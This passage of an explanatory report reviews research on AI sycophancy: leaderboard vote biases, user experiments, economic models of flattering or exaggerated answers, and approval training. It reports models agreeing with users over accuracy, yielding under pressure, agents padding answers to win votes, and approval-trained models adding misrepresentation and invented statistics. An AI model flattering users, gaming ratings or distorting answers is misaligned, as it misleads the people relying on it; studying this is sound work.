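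In 2024 Arena published a weight of 0.249 for answer length. If two models were equally good, the one whose answer was one unit longer on this scale would win about 56% of votes. Without style control, a model that always had this advantage would gain about 43 rating points. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, NVIDIA's own assistant led the best agent-trained one by 21 points before style control, and the two were level afterwards.

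The adjustment covers only those four features, so it misses tone, emoji, tables and confident wording. It also doesn't account for agreement with the user, so a sycophantic model could still benefit from the preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found among Arena voters.

Style control may also remove credit that a model deserves. It cannot distinguish a long answer that covers an important exception from one that repeats itself. It also applies the same average weights to everyone, although Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 9% of users prefer shorter answers. The weights can also vary between settings. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena stopped using style control by default on its leaderboard for models with web search in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently.

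### How well votes track ability

Votes still contain information about ability. Huang and colleagues compared the ten assistants' ratings with their progress on 12 benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.73, or 0.72 with style control. Correlations with individual benchmarks varied widely, from 0.95 for WildBench, on which an AI judge scores chat answers, to 0.10 and −0.30 for the two mathematics competitions.

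Arena's rankings are also fairly consistent over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on models that had not changed. Voters increasingly said that both answers were bad, but in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. The votes are therefore not mostly random, but they could still be inaccurate, since a constant taste for long answers would also produce steady rankings.

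The link between ratings and ability may weaken when developers start training on the votes. In the second stage of Huang and colleagues' experiment, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever". The median answer from the assistant that gained most grew from 61 tokens to 508. That assistant gained 172 points relative to NVIDIA's assistant in the style-controlled ratings, but its benchmark progress rose by only 4 percentage points.

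Across all ten assistants, the correlation between ratings and benchmark progress fell to 0.30 with style control. With so few assistants, that fall could be due to chance, and the second stage used different voters and questions. Some assistants also did well without giving longer answers. One gained 98 points with almost no change in length, and the top-ranked one kept its place while its median answer shrank from 519 tokens to 305.

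### The rules in 2026

Arena has tightened the rule that mattered in the Maverick case. Under its October 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a vendor can publish a score shortly before a model's general release if it first confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. An earlier version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let vendors choose a system prompt for public models, an option that no longer appears in the October text.

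Arena still lets vendors test several anonymous variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any they don't like. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each vendor to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena has done neither, but if a model was tested anonymously before release, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive.

The current policy does not specify how many votes are enough. The 2025 rules in LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* required 2,000 fresh votes, but only if a vendor had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The new label covers more models, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't check when Arena should remove it.

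In October 2026 Arena also introduced an Alignment Index to measure behaviour that voters may not notice. It uses records of AI agents at work to count unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. The main text leaderboard still depends on votes. Vendors can no longer enter a special version under the name of a different release, but they can tune the model they release to all customers to suit voters' tastes.

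## Whether users prefer sycophantic systems

Ratings, clicks and votes suggest that people reward agreement, but these measures also reflect everything else that makes an answer appealing. Experiments that change only how far an assistant sides with the user isolate the effect of agreement better. In most of them, people preferred an assistant that affirmed them to one that challenged them. There is much less evidence that people want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already give.

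### Praise compared with blame

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in Science. The researchers, some of whom also worked on ELEPHANT, first measured how often 11 models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. They write in the abstract that models did so "49% more often than humans", which is easy to misread. On requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a gap of about 48 percentage points. In relative terms, the models endorsed users more than twice as often.

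These rates exclude the majority of answers, which took no explicit position. The 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues gives the full counts. The models explicitly endorsed the user's action in about 25% of their answers to these requests, compared with 12% for people. They explicitly disapproved in 3%, compared with 19% for people. The models' lower rate of disapproval therefore accounts for at least as much of the difference as their higher rate of endorsement.

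Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such answers affect users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit readers had blamed the narrator, then read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns.

Participants rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the supportive model 8–9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In the imagined conflicts, these last two effects reached 62% and 28%. In letters to the other person, half of those who had received supportive replies apologised or admitted fault, compared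 with three-quarters of those who had not.

The main weakness is that the live chats compared unconditional support with unconditional blame, and neither is honest advice. The researchers instructed the less agreeable model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done, even though they had deliberately chosen types of conflict where either side might have a point. Cheng and her co-authors acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Another weakness is that the "dependence" in the title was measured by what people said they would do after a single exchange.

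In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming assistant, compared with about 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chosen assistant had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective.

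A second model edited the neutral assistant's replies to remove any remaining validation, so the assistant was probably less affirming than the chatbots people normally use.

### More agreement than usual

Two studies from late 2026 included something close to an ordinary chatbot. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions. They told the objective version to put accuracy first, hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it, and remain respectful. They told the mildly sycophantic version to express disagreement very gently, and the strongly sycophantic version to agree even when that made it less accurate.

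On factual questions, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a different answer. Separately, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. They then rated it on five-point scales. The table shows how much higher they rated each version than the objective one, after statistical adjustment:

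| Version | Correct after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All four versions scored between 53% and 54.4% on a general knowledge test without pressure, so the instructions changed how readily the model gave in to pressure but not its baseline accuracy. Participants also trusted the objective version less than the default. Neither sycophantic version received significantly higher ratings than the default, although a study with about 50 people per version could easily miss a small difference.

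The participants never saw the factual questions, and the policy questions had no correct answer, so they had no chance to notice that the objective version was more reliable. The results therefore do not show that people preferred false answers.

In a second study, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The tasks may have been too easy for better criticism to matter. If users see no benefit from accuracy, they have little reason to prefer accurate systems.

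Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested extra sycophancy on a larger scale. In their study, 1,510 people in the United States each made ten decisions, some after chatting with an AI. One chatbot imitated consumer products such as ChatGPT. The other had the same instructions, plus an instruction to help participants feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. After each chat, participants rated the conversation and said whether they would like the same chatbot for a later conversation. The researchers acted on this preference for a randomly chosen 1% of participants, so everyone had some reason to answer honestly.

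Participants, who did not know which chatbot they had, liked the more sycophantic one slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. The underlying model had a larger effect. Participants rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o and were about 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it again.

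### A preferred level of agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current chatbots may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. Putting the comparisons in order shows why this is plausible:

| Study | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Better liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Blames the user | Supports the user | More agreeable |
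| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral or challenging | Affirming | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective | Default | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Default | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Similar to consumer products | Extra sycophantic | Less agreeable, by a little |

One explanation is that users dislike both being challenged and being flattered excessively. The dislike of being challenged seems to persist even when the challenge is polite, which makes it harder for a designer to fix than a brusque manner. Cheng and her co-authors wrote supportive and critical replies in both a warm, informal style and a neutral, machine-like one. Warmth reduced the supportive reply's advantage in moral trust, meaning belief in the assistant's integrity, but had no significant effect on ratings of quality or willingness to return. Ibrahim's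 three assistants all had the same instructions on tone. Naveed and Fain did not separate tone from agreement, so bluntness could still explain their result.

The evidence that users dislike excessive sycophancy is weak. Conlon and Schwardmann's study found a tiny penalty for it, and Naveed and Fain found none. In Naveed and Fain's study, the default version may already have been so flattering that people barely noticed the difference between it and the strongly sycophantic version. When a user claimed to like a piece of writing, feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that had a winner for the default version, and in 90.4% for the strongly sycophantic version.

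These studies also don't establish that users like the default level of agreeableness best, because none of them tested a version only slightly less agreeable. The objective version was much less agreeable. On ELEPHANT's prompts, it validated users in 50% of replies, compared with 78% for the default. Users might like a version in between as much as the default, or more.

An experiment in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that users can also prefer more sycophancy than a model shows by default. In blind conversations, 530 people from 52 countries compared an ordinary Llama model with versions that the researchers had trained further on human preferences. The further training made the model more sycophantic, more verbose and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and participants preferred the result. Because several traits changed at once, the experiment can't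 show how much of that preference was for sycophancy, and the model was small, with 8 billion parameters. But it does show that extra sycophancy doesn't necessarily put users off when it comes with other qualities they like.

### What the advice does to decisions

Sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair a conflict in Cheng's experiments, but in Conlon and Schwardmann's it moved them away from their initial leanings. Much of the apparent disagreement between these results comes from the choice of control group.

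Conlon and Schwardmann used 30 tasks, including dividing $3 with a stranger, investing money and estimating a tax bill. Most tasks involved real payments. Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a substantial amount or towards sending little or nothing. They then chatted with one of the two chatbots before deciding or, in the control condition, decided without chatting.

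The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. It nevertheless brought people with opposite leanings closer together:

| Before deciding | Gap between the two groups' decisions |
|---|---|
| No chat | 1.03 standard deviations |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 |

The first reduction, of 0.22 standard deviations, is statistically clear, but the more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect compared with no chat. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% expected AI advice to push the groups further apart instead.

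The most likely explanation is that even slanted advice contains information. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Users may also correct for the slant. Someone who knows that an adviser calls almost every plan "excellent" learns much more when it calls a plan "fine". Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

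Convergence is not always an improvement. If someone meant to give the stranger $2 but gave $1.50 after a chat, there is no correct answer to judge the change against. The evidence of better decisions comes only from the tasks that had a correct answer.

Conlon and Schwardmann's study included a condition with no chat. Without it, their results would have seemed to show that AI sycophancy polarises people, because the more sycophantic chatbot left the groups about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the other chatbot did. Cheng and her co-authors did not test people who received no advice, so their result could mean that support made people less willing to apologise, that blame made them more willing, or both.

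Ibrahim and colleagues tested a related effect by comparing a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, participants who used the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than those who used the neutral one. These outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, but the result gives some reason to suspect that blame from the AI produced part of the effect reported in Science.

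The type of task probably matters as well. A chatbot can explain how tax brackets work, but when someone describes a quarrel with a friend, it has only one side of the story and few facts to add. Conlon and Schwardmann found no less convergence in tasks with a moral element than in other tasks, but deciding how much to give a stranger is not much like deciding whether to apologise to a sister. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is at stake.

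In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, all four versions changed people's opinions about equally often, in roughly 37% of them. Participants lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the default, although the overall difference in confidence loss was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests. Losing confidence is uncomfortable and may partly explain why people rated the objective version lower.

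### Repeated use

In the longest of these experiments, the preference for a sycophantic assistant did not fade with familiarity. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic assistant felt better understood from the start, and this feeling grew over time, even though the assistant did not remember earlier conversations. They also consistently found it more helpful than the other groups found theirs.

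People in the sycophantic group still preferred to ask friends and family for advice rather than the AI, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of this to participants comparing other people with the AI. The neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI, while the difference in the sycophantic group was 0.13.

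These effects are small and all self-reported. The researchers also tested whether the sycophantic assistant reduced participants' intellectual humility or led them to rate themselves more highly than the average person, and found no significant effect on either. They had written the conversation topics around possibly unwise actions to give sycophancy the best chance of making a difference. Because participants received a bonus for finishing all 12 sessions, the study can't show whether sycophancy brings people back when they aren't paid.

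Sycophancy may change what users ask for. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95,000 prompts from 1,015 people who had taken part in a three-week study. Participants with the sycophantic assistant more often asked it for a judgement or decision on a personal question, rather than for information that would help them decide for themselves. In a separate part of the project, 52 people donated their own chat histories. They had underestimated how often they used AI in this way, and when they saw the figures, many were dissatisfied and resolved to do it less. Users' choices in the moment may therefore be a poor guide to what they want on reflection.

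Some of the shift towards AI can be explained without sycophancy. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. The researchers asked them immediately after the conversation, so the change may not have lasted.

### Users' own accounts

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied how people describe sycophancy when no researcher has asked them. They used search terms related to sycophancy to collect 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT between July and December 2025.

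Some users devised their own tests for sycophancy. One, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, proposed deliberately bad business ideas, and it supported them all. Others put the same question to several chatbots, or asked it again with a different slant and saw the answer change. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions to make ChatGPT less agreeable. Users recommended asking questions that gave no hint of the desired answer, and telling ChatGPT what to do rather than what not to do. Some had learned to skip the compliments, and others had moved to a competitor or stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

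A few users were more than irritated when they discovered the flattery. One had believed in a project because of ChatGPT's praise, and abandoned it after concluding that the praise meant nothing. But other users valued the same behaviour, especially those who were isolated, had low self-esteem or were dealing with trauma. Several compared it to the unconditional acceptance that some psychotherapists offer.

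The researchers estimate that about 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and 10% positive. These figures can't be treated as a poll of users, because they come from matching words against lists, which can easily misclassify sarcasm, and because people who post about a chatbot's manners probably feel more strongly about them than most. Much of the praise was also for emotional support, and users who value that support don't necessarily want ChatGPT to agree with false statements.

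These accounts come from people who had noticed the problem, and many users may not notice it. In the live chats run by Cheng and her co-authors, 7% of participants who talked to the supportive model spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% who said so of the model that blamed them.

### The models on sale

If users wanted ever more agreement and vendors supplied it, new models should be more sycophantic than old ones. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this trend in 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They sent each model 60 opening messages, one for each leaning on each of their 30 tasks, and used another model to count the supporting and opposing considerations in each reply.

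Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with extra instructions. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the share of supporting considerations has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is not statistically significant. The estimate is also consistent with a slow rise, but a rise of more than about 1.5 points a year is unlikely.

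This is better evidence about the market than a comparison of two or three products. It is consistent with vendors having settled near a level of sycophancy that users like, but also with vendors having tried to reduce sycophancy while user feedback pushed the other way. Two technical choices make the trend harder to interpret. The researchers counted replies with no considerations on either side (27% of cases) as evenly balanced, which could hide differences between models. They also had to change the AI judge for models added after April 2026, so any difference between the two judges would mainly affect the newest models.

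A larger limitation is that the comparison covers only the first reply to a user who has mentioned which way they lean, whereas nearly all the sycophancy failures in FIGS came later in the conversation. Models could have become more or less likely to give in to insistent users since 2024 without changing these results.

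## Why vendors may gain from agreeable or inflated answers

A vendor could profit from agreeable answers because people enjoy them, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) points out. Economists have found subtler reasons that apply when people must judge advice they can't fully check. Depending on how people check that advice, a vendor may do best with answers close to what the user already thinks, or with answers bolder than the evidence warrants.

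### Yes-men and newspapers

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) modelled how firms that rely on subjective judgements of performance give workers an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion. The incentive comes from the firm's attempt to reward effort, so it can arise even if supervisors don't enjoy flattery.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the incentive to agree. A manager has a rough estimate of some number and asks an employee to find a better one. If nobody will learn the true number, the manager can only reward the employee for coming close to the manager's own estimate. This encourages careful work as long as the employee doesn't know that estimate, because both estimates are based on evidence about the same number. But an employee whose research points to sales of 1,400 units next year will earn more by reporting 1,000 if they have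 heard that the manager expects 1,000.

In this theory, managers should hide their opinions until the employee has reported, but according to the post, real managers with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. One possible explanation in the post is that these managers' own bosses judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Chatbot users often reveal their opinions too, perhaps just because it is natural to mention what you think when you ask a question. The Reddit users who recommended giving ChatGPT no hint of the desired answer were giving the same advice that the theory implies for managers.

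Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. If they are right, subjective judgement doesn't make conformity inevitable, and much depends on how the firm turns judgements into rewards.

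People can also favour agreement when they are only deciding whom to trust. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, showed that a rational reader who is unsure how good a newspaper is will think better of it when its reports match the reader's expectations. Newspapers therefore slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs to build a reputation for quality.

Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a bridge is safe. A perfectly informed newspaper would call such bridges safe 80% of the time. An honest newspaper that is right only 70% of the time would call them safe 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If the reader initially thinks both kinds of newspaper are equally likely, a report of "safe" raises the probability that the newspaper is the perfectly informed one to 56%, and a report of "unsafe" lowers it to 34%. The less accurate newspaper can therefore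 improve its reputation by reporting "safe" more often than its evidence supports. Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory predicts less bias when readers get independent evidence of the truth.

### When agreement itself earns nothing

Agreement can be a sign of quality when the answer is yes or no, but boldness can be one when the answer is an estimate, according to Cheng and Reshidi (2026) in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*. They start from the fact that vendors advertise a model's best results, such as its score on graduate-level mathematics, which tell a user little about how well it handles tax or business questions. In their theory, the vendor earns nothing from agreement and faces no direct penalty when a user checks an answer. It only wants users to believe that the AI is as reliable in their field as advertised, because they will leave once they are convinced that it isn't.

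Suppose a homeowner asks an AI to value a house and mentions expecting it to be worth $500,000, with a standard deviation of $50,000. If the AI were as reliable on this question as advertised, it should give its own evidence 90% of the weight and the homeowner's expectation 10%. In fact its evidence is only as precise as the homeowner's expectation, so each should get half. (The weights are proportional to precision, or inverse variance. In units of $50,000, the precision is 1 for the homeowner's expectation, 9 for the advertised AI's evidence and 1 for the actual AI's.) If the evidence points to $600,000, the actual AI's honest answer is $550,000, while the advertised AI's would be $590,000.

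A more reliable AI therefore gives answers that differ more from what users expect. Across many valuations, the advertised AI's answers would have a standard deviation of about $47,000 around users' expectations, compared with $35,000 for the actual AI's honest answers. A vendor can make the weaker AI look more reliable by moving its answers further from those expectations.

Let T be the distance from the user's expectation to the AI's honest estimate, and Y the distance from that expectation to the answer it gives. Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if |Y| < |T|, so that it is closer to the user's expectation than the honest estimate is. They call it exaggerated if |Y| > |T|. Before release, the vendor chooses a rule for turning T into Y that minimises

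loss = KL(Q‖P) + D₀E[α] + E[α(Y − T)²] / (2v)

where α is the probability that the user checks the answer, which may depend on |Y|, and E is an average over questions. The loss has three parts:

- KL(Q‖P), the relative entropy, measures how much the distribution of the AI's answers, Q, differs from that of the advertised AI's answers, P. This difference can give the weaker AI away even if users never check.
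- D₀E[α] is the cost of revealing lower accuracy. The AI's honest answers miss the truth by more than the advertised AI's would, so each check costs the vendor D₀ on average.
- The last part is the cost of distortion. Moving an answer away from the honest estimate makes it miss by more when a user checks. The variance of the truth around the advertised AI's answers is v, so distortion costs most when the advertised accuracy is high.

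If users check every answer with the same probability a, the best rule multiplies every T by the same factor k. In the house example, k solves

1/k − (5/9)k = 5a(k − 1)

| Share of answers users check | k | Answer when the honest estimate is $550,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | $567,000 |
| 25% | 1.17 | $558,000 |
| 50% | 1.11 | $556,000 |
| All | 1.07 | $553,000 |

The best rule exaggerates departures from the user's expectation by about 34% when users check nothing, and still by 7% when they check everything. Some exaggeration is always worthwhile because the loss from it grows with its square, while the benefit of resembling the advertised AI grows roughly in proportion to it. For a very small exaggeration, the loss is therefore almost zero and the benefit is larger. Cheng and Reshidi conclude that more checking is not a cure, though in this example full checking removes about four-fifths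 of the exaggeration.

### Checking only the surprises

People may accept an answer that fits their expectations but check one that surprises them. If so, an answer close to what the user expects is less likely to expose the AI's lower accuracy.

In the house example, the actual AI's honest answers miss the truth by about $35,000, compared with $16,000 for the advertised AI. An average check would lower a user's log odds that the AI is as good as advertised by D₀, which is about 1.20 here, taking a user who started at 50% down to about 23%. The vendor now does best by imitating a reweighted version of the advertised AI's answers, in which each answer's usual weight is multiplied by exp(−D₀α), where α is the chance that users check it. This cuts the weight of an answer that users are sure to check by about 70% relative to one they never check, which shifts the distribution towards what users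 expect.

If users become more likely to check an answer the more surprising it is, and this probability rises steeply enough, this pull outweighs the incentive to exaggerate, and some answers become sycophantic. Suppose users check the least surprising answers with probability a, and the probability rises sharply to nearly 100% for others. Cheng and Reshidi's condition for sycophancy is then D₀(1 − a) > ½ ln(0.9/0.5), where 0.9 is the weight the advertised AI should give its own evidence and 0.5 is the weight the actual AI should give its own. In the house example, the condition holds whenever a is below about 75%.

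The paper's own illustration has a wider gap in reliability, with weights of 0.97 and 0.3. When users check a quarter of all answers at random, the vendor exaggerates every answer by about 19%. When the checking rate instead rises with how surprising an answer is, from zero towards a quarter, about 85% of answers become sycophantic and only the most surprising ones remain exaggerated. Concentrating checks on surprising answers saves users effort because they check less overall, but it gives the vendor a reason to flatter them.

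The theory also predicts that sycophancy will fade on topics where the AI is almost as reliable as advertised, because the vendor has little to hide, and on topics where the AI knows almost nothing. In the second case, nearly all of the AI's honest estimates would be close to users' expectations, so the vendor would have to spread them out to make the AI look informed.

### What would test the theory

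Cheng and Reshidi prove these results mathematically but do not test them on users or vendors, and some of their assumptions are demanding. They assume that the vendor knows how accurate its AI is in each field, that users update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that a check reveals the exact truth. They also assume that users know the vendor's reporting rule, though not whether their AI is the weaker one. A homeowner who knew both could undo the distortion by dividing the $67,000 departure by 1.34. Real users do not know the vendor's rule, but a vendor could still arrive at a similar one without calculating it, by repeatedly keeping whichever version of a product retains the most users.

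It also may not make sense for people to check surprising answers more. In the theory, a surprising answer is more likely to come from a reliable AI, so a user who only wanted an accurate estimate would check it less. Cheng and Reshidi show that checking surprising answers more is rational only if the stakes rise with surprise faster than the user's confidence in the AI does. For example, an employee might get blamed for a mistake only when it led the firm to depart from its usual practice.

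Researchers could test this assumption by asking people what answer they expect, then recording which answers they look up. To test the theory itself, researchers could train copies of one model with simulated users, some who check answers at random and some who check answers that surprise them, without rewarding agreement in either case. Sycophancy should appear only with the users who check surprising answers. Researchers could also compare a model's accuracy in many fields with how far a user's opinion moves it from its own estimate, much as BASIL did, to see whether sycophancy peaks at intermediate accuracy.

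The evidence on how sycophancy varies by topic is too weak to show whether vendors' incentives explain the variation. Cheng and Reshidi cite a study in which models adopted a self-described expert's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. That fits their theory, but the models may have been less sure about the law and so easier to sway, regardless of the vendor's incentives.

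### Training for sales, votes and likes

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source material. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who saw two messages and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like. The researchers trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

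GPT-4o then looked for problems in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. These are the results with text feedback:

| Task and problem | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Messages with the problem, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 53.0% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
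| | Llama | 54.9% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Most of these increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 40%, but only from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to 13, and Qwen hardly won more often than before. The clearest increase is in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. Llama's posts won more likes after training but contained less disinformation. Their disinformation rate also fell, to 6.64%, when El and Zou trained Llama without text feedback.

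The abstract is more dramatic, partly because it pairs gains and harms from different experiments. It sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the training method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and method. The gains in the abstract are also percentage points above an even split, so a "6.3% increase in sales" means winning about 56% of direct comparisons.

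The measures of harm are crude. "Disinformation" covers any number or statistic that wasn't in the source, such as an invented death toll, but not a false claim without a number. The sales test asked GPT-4o whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive conduct, which is not quite the same as whether it misdescribed the product. El and Zou's example is a pitch that called a watch case silicone when the product description had not mentioned silicone. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't have noticed the discrepancy.

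When the researchers repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, the models gained similar or greater approval. Misrepresentation again rose by an average of 18.0%, and populist language by 19.3%. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. Training for approval therefore doesn't always increase these harms, and the effect depends on what the audience rewards.

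El and Zou also asked people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama's description over the original's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the result with simulated customers. El and Zou treated the 925 choices as independent, but they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs, so the result is less certain than their statistics suggest.

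Misrepresentation cannot explain much of that preference, because at a rate of 2.6% only one or two of the 49 trained descriptions would have contained any. People must have liked something else about the rest, such as a livelier style. The experiment does show that training on simulated customers can produce text that real customers prefer. El and Zou note that real users are better able than the simulated audiences to draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims.

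They also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI blocked the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### How vendors get paid

A vendor's gain from pleasing people depends on how it charges. Under a flat subscription, each additional answer uses computing power and brings in no direct revenue. The vendor profits if flattery persuades people to renew, but not from long flattering conversations themselves.

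Many of the Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues believed that companies deliberately made chatbots sycophantic to keep people engaged. Their belief isn't evidence of what vendors intended, though OpenAI does track whether users return.

Usage-based pricing creates a different incentive. A Morningstar analyst explains in *How Anthropic makes money* that Anthropic's revenue rises as customers use more tokens per task. An agent that fails and has to repeat a task could therefore earn the vendor twice as much as one that succeeds the first time, unless the buyer tracks the cost of each finished task. Longer answers also cost the buyer more, and Arena's voters tended to prefer them.

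Anthropic's revenue depends heavily on existing business customers spending more. According to the research firm Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to 30 September 2026. They accounted for 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest. Net revenue retention was about 900%, so customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total, even allowing for those who had left.

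That figure is a poor measure of quality. Suppose ten companies each spend $100,000, two of them leave because of errors, and the other eight increase their spending to $1,125,000 each. Revenue retention is 900%, even though a fifth of the customers have left. Spending may well have grown because the product was useful, but a vendor that watched only this number could miss the departures.

Advertising adds another evaluator, the advertiser. ChatGPT carries ads on its free and low-cost plans. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) studies these ads. OpenAI uses a language model to work out what a user wants over several turns of conversation, then holds an auction and places a sponsored message (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). Since April 2026, advertisers can pay per click, which lets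 them compare ChatGPT directly with Google and Meta.

Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, reported in November that shops earned $0.89 from each visit through a ChatGPT ad and $2.45 from each visit through a Google search ad. At Google's rate of return, a ChatGPT click would be worth about $0.26 to an advertiser, but one known account had paid $1.72.

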